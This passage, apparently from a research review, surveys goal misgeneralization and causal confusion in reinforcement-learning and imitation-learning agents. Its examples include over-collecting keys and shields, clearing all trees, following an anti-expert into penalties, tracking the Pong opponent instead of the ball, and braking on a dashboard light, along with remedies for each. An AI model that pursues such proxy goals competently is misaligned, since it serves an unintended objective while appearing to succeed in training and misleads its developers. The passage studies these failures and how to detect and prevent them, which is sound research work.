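| Best possible return | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Highest return so far | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Current average return | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| True regret | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Estimated regret | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The mouse has the most to learn in the second level, but ACCEL would keep the first and discard the second. The regret-based methods had picked out distinguishing levels in the cheese mazes, but with this estimate they did not reliably pick out the levels with plentiful keys. This affected ACCEL more than prioritized level replay, probably because ACCEL also makes edited copies of the levels it wrongly keeps.

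Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed that the estimate was at fault by replacing it with the true maximum. Their program considered every order in which a mouse could pick up three keys and open three chests, calculated each sequence's return from the shortest paths between objects, and took the highest. With 3 keys and 10 chests, there are 6 orders for the keys, 720 ordered choices of three chests, and 5 ways to interleave the two so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest, for a total of 21,600 sequences. The total is the same with 10 keys and 3 chests. With the true maximum, ACCEL generalized correctly at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

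Few realistic tasks are small enough to solve this way. The researchers suggest training a second agent to find out how much reward a level offers, or using the value estimates the agent already learns. The second suggestion may have a weakness, because those estimates can misgeneralize too, as the critic's did in CoinRun.

ACCEL depends less on a good estimate when its edits can create the missing levels, as in the cheese mazes. When the last edit to each level randomly made either keys or chests scarce, ACCEL filled its store with scarce-chest levels even with the flawed estimate.

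### Shields after the monsters have gone

In Keys and Chests, a designer has to change the levels between training and test, whereas in the monster gridworld built by Shah and colleagues, the agent changes its own situation just by playing for longer. The 14-by-14 grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case both the monster and the shield disappear. It gains nothing for picking up a shield.

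While there are monsters, a shield can easily be worth more than an apple. In one example game, an unprotected agent loses 4 points in three steps. Each shield removes one monster, so the agent can never use more than five. Once the monsters are gone, it should ignore the shields and collect apples.

The game needed some adjustment before it gave a clear result. In an early version, the agent ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster than the agent by giving each a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn.

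They then trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them on episodes of 200 steps. For each training length, they trained ten agents with different random seeds, dropped the best and the worst, and tested the other eight in 100 episodes each. Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving, so the agents with short episodes were not simply undertrained.

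Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, but trained agents often destroy them all soon afterwards. Agents trained on 25-step episodes then kept pursuing shields and collected fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the 200-step group. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, which suggests that they mostly did so by accident.

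The training rewards distinguished apples from shields. Even the agents with 25-step episodes ate some apples and earned a point for each, while they earned nothing for shields. Shah and colleagues stress that training therefore contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, unlike in CoinRun, and that agents with the wrong goal could still do well in training.

The agents can learn the wrong goal because training reinforces moves that raise expected future reward as well as moves that earn reward immediately. Suppose an agent surrounded by monsters expects to score 1 point over the rest of the episode without a shield and 3 points with one. Picking up a shield then raises its expected score by 2 points, so training makes the move more likely even though the shield itself earns no points. With no monsters left, a shield should add nothing to the expected score, but an agent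 trained on 25-step episodes has hardly any experience of that situation, so it has little chance to learn when shields stop being useful.

Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of possible goals, from preferring shields only when monsters are present to always preferring them. The agents trained on 25-step episodes fell between these two goals. They collected too many shields, but fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would have, and they still ate apples. Because their mistake is one of degree, whether their reward counts as "low" depends on how many missed apples the designer would tolerate.

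The remedy was to use longer training episodes. The designer had to let them run past the point where the situation changes, but didn't have to move any objects or know that shields had become a proxy.

### When success changes the situation

Another gridworld from the same paper has no separate test. The agent keeps learning for as long as it plays, and it earns a point for each tree it chops down in a 10-by-10 grid with at most ten trees. Trees grow back faster when more are standing. Under Shah and colleagues' formula, the probability that a new tree appears at each step is about 29% if nine trees remain, about 9% if one remains, and one in a million if none remain.

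At first the agent chops so poorly that trees are always plentiful, and chopping faster earns it more reward. As it improves, it clears nearly all the trees, and its reward then stays close to zero for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent never recovered.

Shah and colleagues count the clearing phase as goal misgeneralization, with "chop trees as fast as possible" as the proxy goal. This case is less clear than the shields because the agent may not have known the consequences of clearing the trees. It had little experience of how slowly they return when few are left. But the example shows that an agent's own actions can be enough to end the conditions under which its strategy worked.

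### Imperfect proxies and denser feedback

Running to the end wall in CoinRun did not reduce the agent's reward in training. Keys and shields are imperfect proxies because pursuing them at the wrong moment slightly reduces reward even in training. An ideal learner would therefore eventually stop pursuing them at those moments.

In practice, the small loss in score did not correct the agents in the monster gridworld, which still pursued too many shields after 3 billion steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theory of rare distinguishing levels suggests that this happens because real training accepts any policy whose average score is close enough to the best. A policy can come close by losing a lot in a few levels or very little in all of them. Small losses across all levels are harder to spot because no training level looks like a clear failure.

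The agent may also have learned to pursue keys because they are a denser goal than chests, meaning that it can achieve this goal more often. Langosco and colleagues suggest this as one reason the agent collected more keys than it needed, and cite earlier research that found learners with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it. People, for example, care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

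The game supports the density explanation only weakly. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, a skilled agent picks up three keys and opens three chests, so it reaches both goals equally often. But keys come first, which could matter early in training, when an agent may find a key and run out of time before reaching a chest. The explanation fits the monster gridworld less well, since apples give reward immediately and shields never do. The agents seem to have pursued shields because shields were useful, not because they gave denser reward.

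Neither experiment varied density separately from usefulness. A future experiment could do so by letting a single key open several chests. Picking up a key would then be rarer than opening a chest, and if agents still collected too many keys, density could not be the reason.

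## Another player as the cue: the sphere guide and Pong

In most of the cases so far, researchers chose the misleading feature before training began. In the next two, they noticed that agents trained for other purposes relied on another player, then built tests of that reliance. Throughout training, that player's movements had been an excellent guide to what the agent should do.

### The expert and the anti-expert

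In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a DeepMind team set out to train agents that learn by watching others. They put an agent in a 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres. As Shah and colleagues describe the task, each episode has a random correct order for visiting the spheres, which the agent isn't told. The agent gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. In some episodes, a scripted expert visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent can follow it instead of finding the order by trial and error. The expert may vanish partway through, so the agent also has to remember the route.

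The expert's path is the cue, and the confounder is the program that gives the expert and the scoring code the same order. The expert is never wrong, so α, the share of distinguishing levels, is zero.

The agent gets no reward for following the expert, but the developers encouraged it by also training the network to predict where the expert was relative to the agent. They list this attention to the expert among the few ingredients needed for the skill. The DeepMind team wanted an agent that follows, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues made their dish prominent to provoke goal misgeneralization.

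The agent learned to visit the spheres correctly, usually on its first try, and could repeat the route long after the expert had left. Edward Hughes, one of its developers, then told Shah's team how it behaved with a bad guide. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe this as behaviour "that we didn't design".

### What the four conditions control for

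Shah and colleagues present the case as four conditions, three observed and one imagined.

| Condition | What changes | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing | Follows the expert and collects reward |
| Flipped view | The agent sees the world upside down | Gets stuck near the top of the map |
| Anti-expert | The partner visits the spheres in a wrong order | Follows the partner and collects penalties |
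| Intended behaviour (imagined) | The partner visits the spheres in a wrong order | Follows at first, then explores after a penalty |

The training condition shows that the agent learned the task, so a later failure can't come from poor training. The agent's helplessness with the flipped view shows what a capability failure looks like in this world. If the agent had also lost its skills with the anti-expert, it should have looked similar, but it still found its way around every obstacle.

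The anti-expert separates the cue from the reward, because following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order require different routes. The partner also stays for the whole episode in these tests, but this change is probably harmless, since in training the partner left at random and so will sometimes have stayed to the end.

The agent can be judged against the sensible agent that Shah and colleagues imagine. A sensible agent would also follow the anti-expert at first, because every earlier partner was reliable. In their illustration, it follows the partner to the yellow sphere and then the purple one, receives a penalty there, and starts looking for the right order itself. Continuing to follow the partner after repeated penalties is therefore evidence of a wrong goal, but visiting the first wrong sphere is not.

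Shah and colleagues published the agent's scores only as a chart, which shows that it did far worse with the anti-expert than a random policy would. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. Because this agent was good at following, its total reward became negative and kept falling.

### Why the penalties did not correct the agent

The agent observes its past reward, so in principle it could detect the penalties and stop following the other player. Penalties change the network's weights during training, but not during the test. A network with memory can also react to a penalty within an episode, but this will help the agent only if such reactions increased its reward in training.

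Here they probably didn't. The expert was always right when it was present, so a penalty could only mean that the agent had entered a wrong sphere. The best response was to follow the expert more closely.

Even an ideal learner would have had this problem. Let p be the share of partners in training that lead the agent wrong, and a the chance that an agent following a good partner gets a penalty by accident at a given sphere. If a bad partner always leads to a penalty, the probability that the partner is bad after k penalties in a row is:

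p / (p + (1 − p) × aᵏ)

If p = 0, this probability stays at zero however many penalties the agent gets. With the invented values p = 0.01 and a = 0.05, it rises to 17% after one penalty, 80% after two and 99% after three. A few unreliable partners in training would therefore be enough for an ideal learner to know when to stop following a partner.

The agent's developers suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns whom to copy. In real training, more than 1% of the partners might need to be bad ones, since the mouse in Cheese in the Corner still misgeneralized when 1% of its training levels distinguished the cheese from the corner.

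### Whether following was a mistake

The same DeepMind team later presented following as the agent's main achievement. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) reports that their agents can imitate a human in real time in new situations. One could therefore object that an agent copying whoever is there has learned exactly what its developers wanted.

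One answer to this objection is that the reward still determines what is right at test, unlike in the yellow-line maze. The scoring code penalises a wrong order whoever the partner is, so by that measure following the anti-expert is a mistake.

It is less clear that the mistake is a wrong goal. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which with an anti-expert means working out the order from rewards and penalties. They list moving around the environment and imitating another agent among this agent's capabilities, but not working out an order. If the agent had never learned to do that, it lacked a skill. A fifth condition, with no partner at any point, would help settle this, because an agent that finds the order alone but follows an anti-expert into penalties has the skill and isn't using it.

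### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and each scores when the other misses. The first to reach 21 points wins. An agent's score is its points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) describe a shortcut they found in this game while building agents whose decisions people can read. These agents, called SCoBots, start from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. They compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, and use those relations to choose a move. After training, the researchers convert the part that chooses the move into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions.

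The Pong agent's tree depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found that the game moves the opponent's paddle towards the ball's height with a small delay. When they had a random player play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball every ten frames, the correlation was 99.6%. It may be lower in skilled play, where the opponent misses more often. The ball also flickers on the screen, which Delfosse and colleagues suggest makes the paddle a more reliable signal of where the ball is.

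To test whether agents depended on the opponent, the researchers used two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In the other, called LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits the ball back. When the opponent was invisible, scores fell to the level of random play for both SCoBots and ordinary networks that learn from the screen image.

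In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) change the memory of Atari games while they run, because nobody outside the original developers has the source code. They explain that two memory cells in Pong hold the opponent's position. Changing one does nothing, because the game overwrites it at the next step, but changing the other moves the paddle. To create LazyEnemy, their program checks the ball's direction and keeps restoring the opponent's old position while the ball approaches the agent.

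### How far the scores fell

In the HackAtari experiments, agents trained on ordinary Pong with PPO, the method also used to train the CoinRun agent, scored 16.0 on average in the ordinary game. Against the lazy opponent they scored −12.6, equivalent to losing a game by about 21 to 8. Agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1 against it, so the altered game is no harder to master.

Human players averaged −13.7 in the ordinary game and −12.2 in the altered one, so the change barely affected them, but it lowered the PPO agents' score by nearly 29 points. This difference is more relevant than the scores in the altered game, which were about the same for people and agents. There may have been as few as three human players.

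Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with six training methods in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Other teams had trained and published most of these agents, so the shortcut doesn't depend on one laboratory's setup. The last column below shows how much of each agent's lead over random play remained in the altered game, using the random-play scores from the 2024 papers (−20.7 in the ordinary game and −20.1 in the altered one).

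| Training method | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Lead over random play that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 13% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 28% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 13% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 5% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 10% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 88% |

Scores collapsed for five of the six agents, but IMPALA's scores in the two games are so close that their margins of error overlap. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's network or training method may explain this, but their evidence doesn't settle which. They write in one place that only IMPALA used a more complex network, and in another that their PPO agent had an IMPALA-style one. If the second statement is right, the network can't be the whole explanation, because PPO's scores collapsed. IMPALA was also a weaker player than most of the others to begin with, so its stability isn't evidence that relying on the ball makes a better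 player.

### A wrong goal or a wrong way to find the ball

*HackAtari* treats shortcuts of this kind as goal misgeneralization. The falling scores show that most of the agents relied on the opponent, but an agent could have the right goal, returning the ball, and a bad way of locating it. That would be causal confusion, in which a learner relies on a variable that merely correlates with the true cause.

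Testing the agent against the lazy opponent can distinguish between these explanations because that opponent's paddle stays visible, whereas the invisible opponent leaves no paddle for the agent to pursue. If the agent's goal were to stay level with the opponent, it should line up with the motionless paddle and let the ball go past. Measuring the vertical distance between the paddles would show how consistently it does so. The final score can't show this, because an agent that lines up perfectly with the opponent's paddle and one that moves erratically both lose.

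Delfosse and colleagues also showed that agents don't need to see the opponent. When they removed it from the list of objects a SCoBot receives, the resulting agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents with the full list, and could also play against the invisible opponent. When they instead left the opponent in the list but gave an extra reward for keeping the paddle near the ball's height, the agents still did not come to rely on the opponent. The extra reward could also work for a network that learns from pixels, which has no list of objects to edit.

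### What found and planted correlations say about frequency

The Pong result is evidence that shortcuts can arise even when nobody has planted a correlation, as researchers did in the earlier cases. Pong is part of the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games released in 2013 that has become the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning. The shortcut went unreported for about a decade because researchers usually trained and tested agents in the same game, where relying on the opponent works.

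The sphere case is in between, since its developers chose an expert guide that was always right but had not planned for what the agent would do with a bad one.

Two discoveries don't show how often spurious correlations lead to goal misgeneralization, because researchers report the correlations that led to a failure and no one has counted the ones that agents ignored. Shah and colleagues propose measuring this rate directly, by varying features that stayed fixed in training and counting how many result in this failure.

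Blüml and colleagues' study comes closest to such a count. HackAtari had grown from 50 variations of 16 games to more than 224 variations of 33 games, and they published scores for 32 of these variations across 17 games. The PPO agent lost more than half its score in 18 of the 32. In the others it lost less, and in some it improved.

Those 18 failures have several causes, however. In River Raid, changing only the colours reduced the agent's score from 16,186 to 368. The agent more likely failed to recognise objects than learned a wrong goal. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing it. When the researchers removed the monkeys and other dangers, the agent scored zero. That failure comes from a badly chosen reward, so it resembles specification gaming. In the 2024 experiments, even agents trained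 in the safe version of Kangaroo scored zero, so a zero there isn't evidence of a shortcut either.

Blüml and colleagues chose mostly changes that make a game easier, because a lower score in a harder game could just reflect the difficulty. To check that the changes were easy for people, they had about 130 players practise one game each for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and a changed version for 15 minutes each. People improved in 13 of the 15 games, while even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10. This is good evidence that greater difficulty didn't cause the agents' lower scores. But the researchers had picked these variations partly because most agents did badly in them, so the results can't show how common such failures are.

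### Looking for a cue nobody planted

One way to start looking for shortcuts is to record the position of every object on the screen and calculate which ones move together. In Pong, this would have identified the opponent's paddle. But a high correlation shows only that a shortcut is available, and IMPALA's result suggests that an agent can play the same game without depending on it.

The decision tree of a readable agent such as a SCoBot can show which of the available features that agent uses, but it offers only a hypothesis about the image-based networks people usually train. Using a SCoBot also doesn't prevent shortcut learning, since one learned the Pong shortcut. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, agents that receive objects instead of pixels performed well with new colours but still did badly after most changes to gameplay.

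Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision, were misleading in Pong. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer would have concluded that the agent was watching the ball. Such a map shows that an object affects the network's decision but not how the network uses it.

The most direct test is to change one feature of the game and keep the rest the same. If the feature is another player, this means hiding it, freezing it or making it unreliable. An agent trained in the changed game provides a baseline for how well that game can be played. The test still depends on someone thinking of the right feature to change, and a feature that never varied in training, such as the expert's reliability, is easy to overlook.

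Editing the game's memory also lets researchers control a correlation that the original game contained by accident. Agents could train on a mixture of games with ordinary and lazy opponents, where α is the share of games with lazy ones. The HackAtari scores for PPO agents already cover α = 0 and α = 1. Training at values in between would show how much contrary evidence an agent needs before it stops relying on the accidental cue.

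## Imitation learning: the previous action on the screen

An agent can also learn a misleading cue through imitation learning, which doesn't require a reward. A program records what an expert observes and does at each moment of a task, and a network learns from the recordings to act the same way. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the network only to predict the expert's action from the observation. Imitation learning is useful where a reward function is hard to write or where trial and error is dangerous, as in driving.

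The recordings contain only situations the expert got into. Once the network is in control, its actions affect what it observes next, and small mistakes can lead to situations the expert always avoided. Researchers call this distributional shift. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows how this shift can expose a cue that looked harmless in the recordings.

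### The brake light

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn from the same recordings, but one of them receives the images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the network with less information drives well. The one that sees the dashboard does not, because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

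Such a useless rule can score well, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the driver brakes ten times in 1,000 frames, for 20 frames each time, and the light is on whenever the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the ten frames where the driver starts braking and the ten where the driver stops, so it is right 98% of the time. A network that brakes in response to pedestrians but is wrong in 3% of the frames would score lower. But a car controlled by the first rule would never brake, because the light is off at the start and comes on only after the car has braked.

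A causal graph shows the mistake by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. An arrow leads from the pedestrian to the driver's braking, but no arrow leads from the light to the braking. Arrows also lead from the previous scene and the driver's previous action to everything in the current picture. The pedestrian is there because they were there a moment ago, and the light is on because the driver was already braking. The pedestrian is therefore the cause, the light is the cue, and the previous scene and action together are the confounder, as the level generator was in CoinRun.

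An intervention sets a variable from outside, whatever would normally determine it. In the graph, this removes every arrow pointing into that variable and leaves the others in place. Causal researchers write it with the operator "do", and the invented recording shows the difference it makes:

P(brake | light on) = 190 / 200 = 95%

P(brake | do(light on)) = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

The first line describes frames in which the light happened to be on. The second describes what the driver would do if someone switched the light on by hand at random moments. The driver would brake no more often than usual, so the light does not cause braking. Putting a pedestrian in front of the car would make the driver brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that correctly predicts the expert's response to every intervention must have the right causal graph. Moving the coin in CoinRun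 was the same kind of intervention.

### Five tasks with and without the cue

To measure the effect, the researchers trained pairs of networks on five tasks: MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents that had learned each task by reinforcement learning.

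In the confounded version of each task, the network also received the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, this was an extra number among the inputs, and in the Atari games it was a small white digit in the lower left corner of the screen. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the Atari images had no digit. The networks for the two versions had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations.

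Networks trained on the original inputs approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. Networks that were also shown the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. Both kinds predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. In Pong, the network shown the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the one without it, but played worse.

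This test didn't require moving anything, unlike the tests in CoinRun and the cheese maze. The digit always shows the previous action, but in the recordings a competent expert chose that action, and at test the learner chooses it. Held-out recordings can't reveal the problem, because the expert produced those too.

De Haan and colleagues tried to identify the cue in MountainCar from the recordings by measuring how many bits of information each input provides about the expert's next action.

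| Input | Information about the action | Information once the previous state and action are known |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The previous action is more informative than one of the two real causes, so a strong correlation doesn't identify a cause. Someone using standard causal discovery methods would rely on the last column and conclude that none of the three inputs is a cause. The car's physics determines its present state from its previous state and action, so the present state adds almost no information once those are known. The previous action can't add information to itself, so its true value in that column is zero. The 0.027 is therefore estimation error, and it is as large as the other two values.

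### History in a driving simulator

Unlike the artificial digit, a car's recent movements are an ordinary input for a driving system, and they reveal its previous actions just as well. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for two networks that learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which received the car's past positions. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the expert's actions, so lower is better.

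| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network without history predicted the expert less well but drove almost twice as far. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, can't easily explain this, because the network with history also did better on recordings it had never seen. De Haan and colleagues go somewhat too far in calling the results strong evidence that the problem is common in realistic settings, because the ranges for interventions and collisions overlap and the comparison doesn't show which part of the history misled the network. But they also cite two other driving studies, from 2006 and 2019, in which access to the past made imitation worse.

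*Aero-VPA* (2026), a paper on drone flight, summarises several forms of the problem that later researchers named. A "copycat" policy repeats its own last action, and driving policies that observe their speed can suffer from an "inertia problem". The drone policy in *Aero-VPA* copied the last velocity command it had sent. When the researchers withheld that command, the policy relied on the drone's measured velocity instead. Removing one cue may therefore just make a policy rely on the next best one.

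Directing a network's attention to the right part of the picture doesn't solve this either. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to reduce causal confusion in driving and Atari games, but it is not designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading correlation extends over time.

### One policy for all candidate graphs

De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts with every possible causal graph and chooses among them later, much as ACE kept two candidate rewards in CoinRun. A graph is a list, G, with a 1 for each input that causes the expert's action and a 0 for each input that doesn't. MountainCar has three inputs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible graphs. If the previous action is the third input, the correct graph is (1, 1, 0).

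The first step is to train a single network for all the graphs:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of inputs, and ⊙ multiplies it by G entry by entry, which sets every input with a zero in G to zero. The network also receives G itself, so it can distinguish an input that is really zero from one that is hidden. Training draws a new random G each time, so the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from any subset of the inputs. After training, it contains both the policy that relies on the pedestrian and the one that relies on the light.

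The second step is to choose a graph by intervention, and there are two ways to do this. The first is to run the policies. The program picks a graph, has the corresponding policy play a whole episode and records the total reward. It then fits a weight to each input, according to whether episodes with that input went better or worse, and tries promising graphs more often. In Pong, where the researchers compressed each image into 30 numbers, there are about a billion possible graphs but only 30 weights to estimate. Fitting one weight per input assumes that each input helps or harms independently of the others.

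In the other method, the program runs a mixture of the policies to collect situations, then selects those where policies based on different graphs differ most in their actions. In the driving example, an empty road with the brake light on would be such a situation. The expert gives the right action for each selected situation, and the program favors graphs whose policies match the expert's answers.

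In MountainCar and Hopper, both methods found the correct graph. Running the policies took tens of episodes, while DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks an expert about situations the learner gets into, needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to achieve similar rewards. In the Atari games, running the policies improved all three confounded agents and fully closed the gap in Pong and UpNDown, but asking the expert didn't help. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

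Running the policies requires somebody to score each episode, and pure imitation doesn't have those scores. The method needs only a total per episode, which is less than reinforcement learning usually gets. But the trial runs must also be safe, and ruling out a graph could mean testing a car that never brakes.

The remedy also searches for the causes of the expert's actions, which may not be what a good player should watch. In Pong, it discarded the digit and kept the ball and both paddles. The expert had been trained with PPO. Agents trained with that method mostly collapsed when the opponent's paddle stopped tracking the ball, so the expert may also have relied on that paddle, in which case a perfect imitator would too.

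### A robot and six irrelevant cubes

Masking an input works only if the cue and the causes are in separate inputs. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three input numbers with a rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Camera images are harder because a network's internal features rarely correspond to single objects.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that the separation isn't necessary in theory, and apply the method to a simulated two-armed robot. One arm must pick up a red cube and pass it to the other. In every training demonstration, six other cubes lie on the table in fixed places. The test removes these six cubes, which should, if anything, make the task easier.

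A standard imitation method completed the transfer in 89% of runs with the cubes present and 23% without them. The version that trained with random masks and then searched for the best one completed 96% and 82%. Training with random masks produced part of the gain, since a randomly chosen mask achieved 48% without the cubes. The search added the rest, although it could try only a tiny fraction of the possible masks for 153,600 image features.

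### Changing how the episode starts

Even when no expert can answer questions and nobody can score trial runs, an experimenter may be able to choose how each demonstration begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this control to find cues by starting the expert from randomly chosen states and examining only the first picture and the first few actions.

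No previous action exists at the first moment, so a feature that shows the previous action will be unrelated to the starting state, whereas a feature such as the angle of a pole depends directly on it. The program keeps a feature if at least one variable of the starting state is statistically related to both that feature and one of the expert's early actions. It hides all other features and then trains the imitator as usual.

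The researchers tested this on two tasks. In CartPole, where the goal is to balance a pole on a moving cart, a square in the corner changed from green to red according to the previous action. In Reacher, where the goal is to move a two-jointed arm to a target, the position of a red dot showed the two previous motor commands. Hiding the features the program identified made the imitators much better in both tasks. In CartPole, they performed almost as well as imitators for which a person had covered the cue by hand. In Reacher, a gap remained, probably because the image features did not fully separate the dot from the arm.

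Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations and under their assumptions, the program never hides a real cause. Avoiding that error means leaving some spurious cues visible. For example, the speedometer reading and the driver's braking both depend on the car's starting speed, so the program would keep the speedometer even if the driver never looked at it.

### Confounders missing from the recordings

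All of these methods assume that the misleading variable is in the imitator's input. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) studies confounders that the recordings leave out, so there is nothing in the input to cover. In its example, an imitator learns to set airline prices. The human experts know about seasons and events that are missing from the data. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the prices, but neither the experts nor the imitator observes them.

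They model each recorded action as the expert's decision plus noise:

recorded action = expert's decision(state, what only the expert knows) + noise

The noise also influences the states, so an imitator that fits actions to states learns some of the noise as if it were the expert's intention. The method assumes that noise from more than k steps ago is unrelated to the current noise. The history up to that point can then serve as an instrument, a variable that helps predict the current state but is unrelated to the current noise. The program first learns to predict from this older history how an episode will continue. It then trains the imitator on the predicted continuations, in which the current state is no longer linked to the current noise. The older history also contains hints about the season.

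This worked better than the alternatives in the pricing task and three simulated robot tasks. In the pricing task, plain behavioural cloning earned little more than random actions, and giving it the history made hardly any difference while the noise remained. This qualifies the driving results, since access to the past isn't harmful in itself and an imitator may need it to infer what the expert knew.

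The advantage shrinks as k grows. When Shao and colleagues set k to 20 steps in the pricing task, the method did about as well as one that ignores the seasons, because a history that old contains little information about the present. The method also requires that the noise be added to the action and that someone supply a value or upper limit for k, which data generally can't confirm.

### Correlations that the learner creates

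In imitation learning, the expert's behaviour produces the misleading correlation, but in reinforcement learning the agent's own habits can produce one. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

One of their examples is a maze with two goals at the far end, one green and one purple. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal of that colour and loses 1 for reaching the other. At first, it has to remember the signal. But once it always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it can choose the correct goal from its location alone and forget the signal without losing any reward.

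The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal. Their test scores rose early in training, then fell as they settled on fixed routes and became worse at handling detours.

For example, the correlation develops in a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, where the agent is rewarded for opening the door only if it has the key. In a 2025 follow-up, Suau calculated how often an agent standing next to the door already has the key. An agent that moves at random, and so chooses the better of two moves half the time, has it in 83.2% of cases. An agent that chooses the better move 90% of the time has it in 99.9%. As the agent improves, it reaches the door without the key less often, so it has fewer chances to learn to check for the key.

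Training on older experience helps because the agent behaved in more varied ways earlier in training. DQN, which learns from a store of past moves, handled detours well when the store held 100,000 moves but got worse in the maze when it held only the latest 10,000.

Suau's follow-up found that it also matters whether training scores a move by the total reward that follows or by its advantage, which is that total minus the average for the situation. Suppose an agent chooses well 90% of the time and judges situations only by location. Next to the door, going for it with the key has an advantage of just 0.006, because this is what nearly always happens. Going for it without the key has an advantage of −0.994, so the rare mistake affects training far more than another routine success. In three small test environments, PPO agents trained on advantages coped with detours. Most PPO programs rescale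 the advantages in each batch, which removes the effect and may explain the earlier failures. Suau draws no conclusions about larger environments.

### Does causal confusion explain wrong goals?

Goal misgeneralization can look like a direct consequence of causal confusion, especially where the cue is easier to learn than the cause, as in CoinRun. If it always were, any method that fixed causal confusion would also prevent agents from learning wrong goals.

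However, causal confusion often leads to a loss of skill instead. A car that never brakes isn't competently pursuing another goal. When the six cubes disappeared, Chen and colleagues' robot still touched the correct cube in 87% of runs, but lifted it in only 54% and passed it on in 23%. It still went for the right object but handled it worse. In the maze with ice, the agent walks efficiently to the wrong goal, but it may still be trying to reach the signalled colour and be mistaken about which colour was signalled.

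Some wrong goals also don't involve mistaking a correlate for a cause. In Keys and Chests, keys do help the agent earn reward, up to a point. In the yellow-line maze, nothing in training made colour rather than shape the cause, or the reverse. Widening the term "causal confusion" to include these cases would make it mean little more than learning the wrong thing.

Causal confusion is one way an agent can acquire a wrong goal, but only if the cue is something the agent can pursue. A brake light or a digit on the screen doesn't meet that condition.

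Training on more varied data, the usual remedy for both problems, is not guaranteed to affect a correlation that nobody has identified. For example, Chen and colleagues trained the standard method on demonstrations in which the irrelevant cubes varied in colour and position, and changed how often all six were present. The shares in the table follow from their sampling formula.

| Irrelevant cubes in training | Scenes with all six cubes | Successful transfers with no irrelevant cubes |
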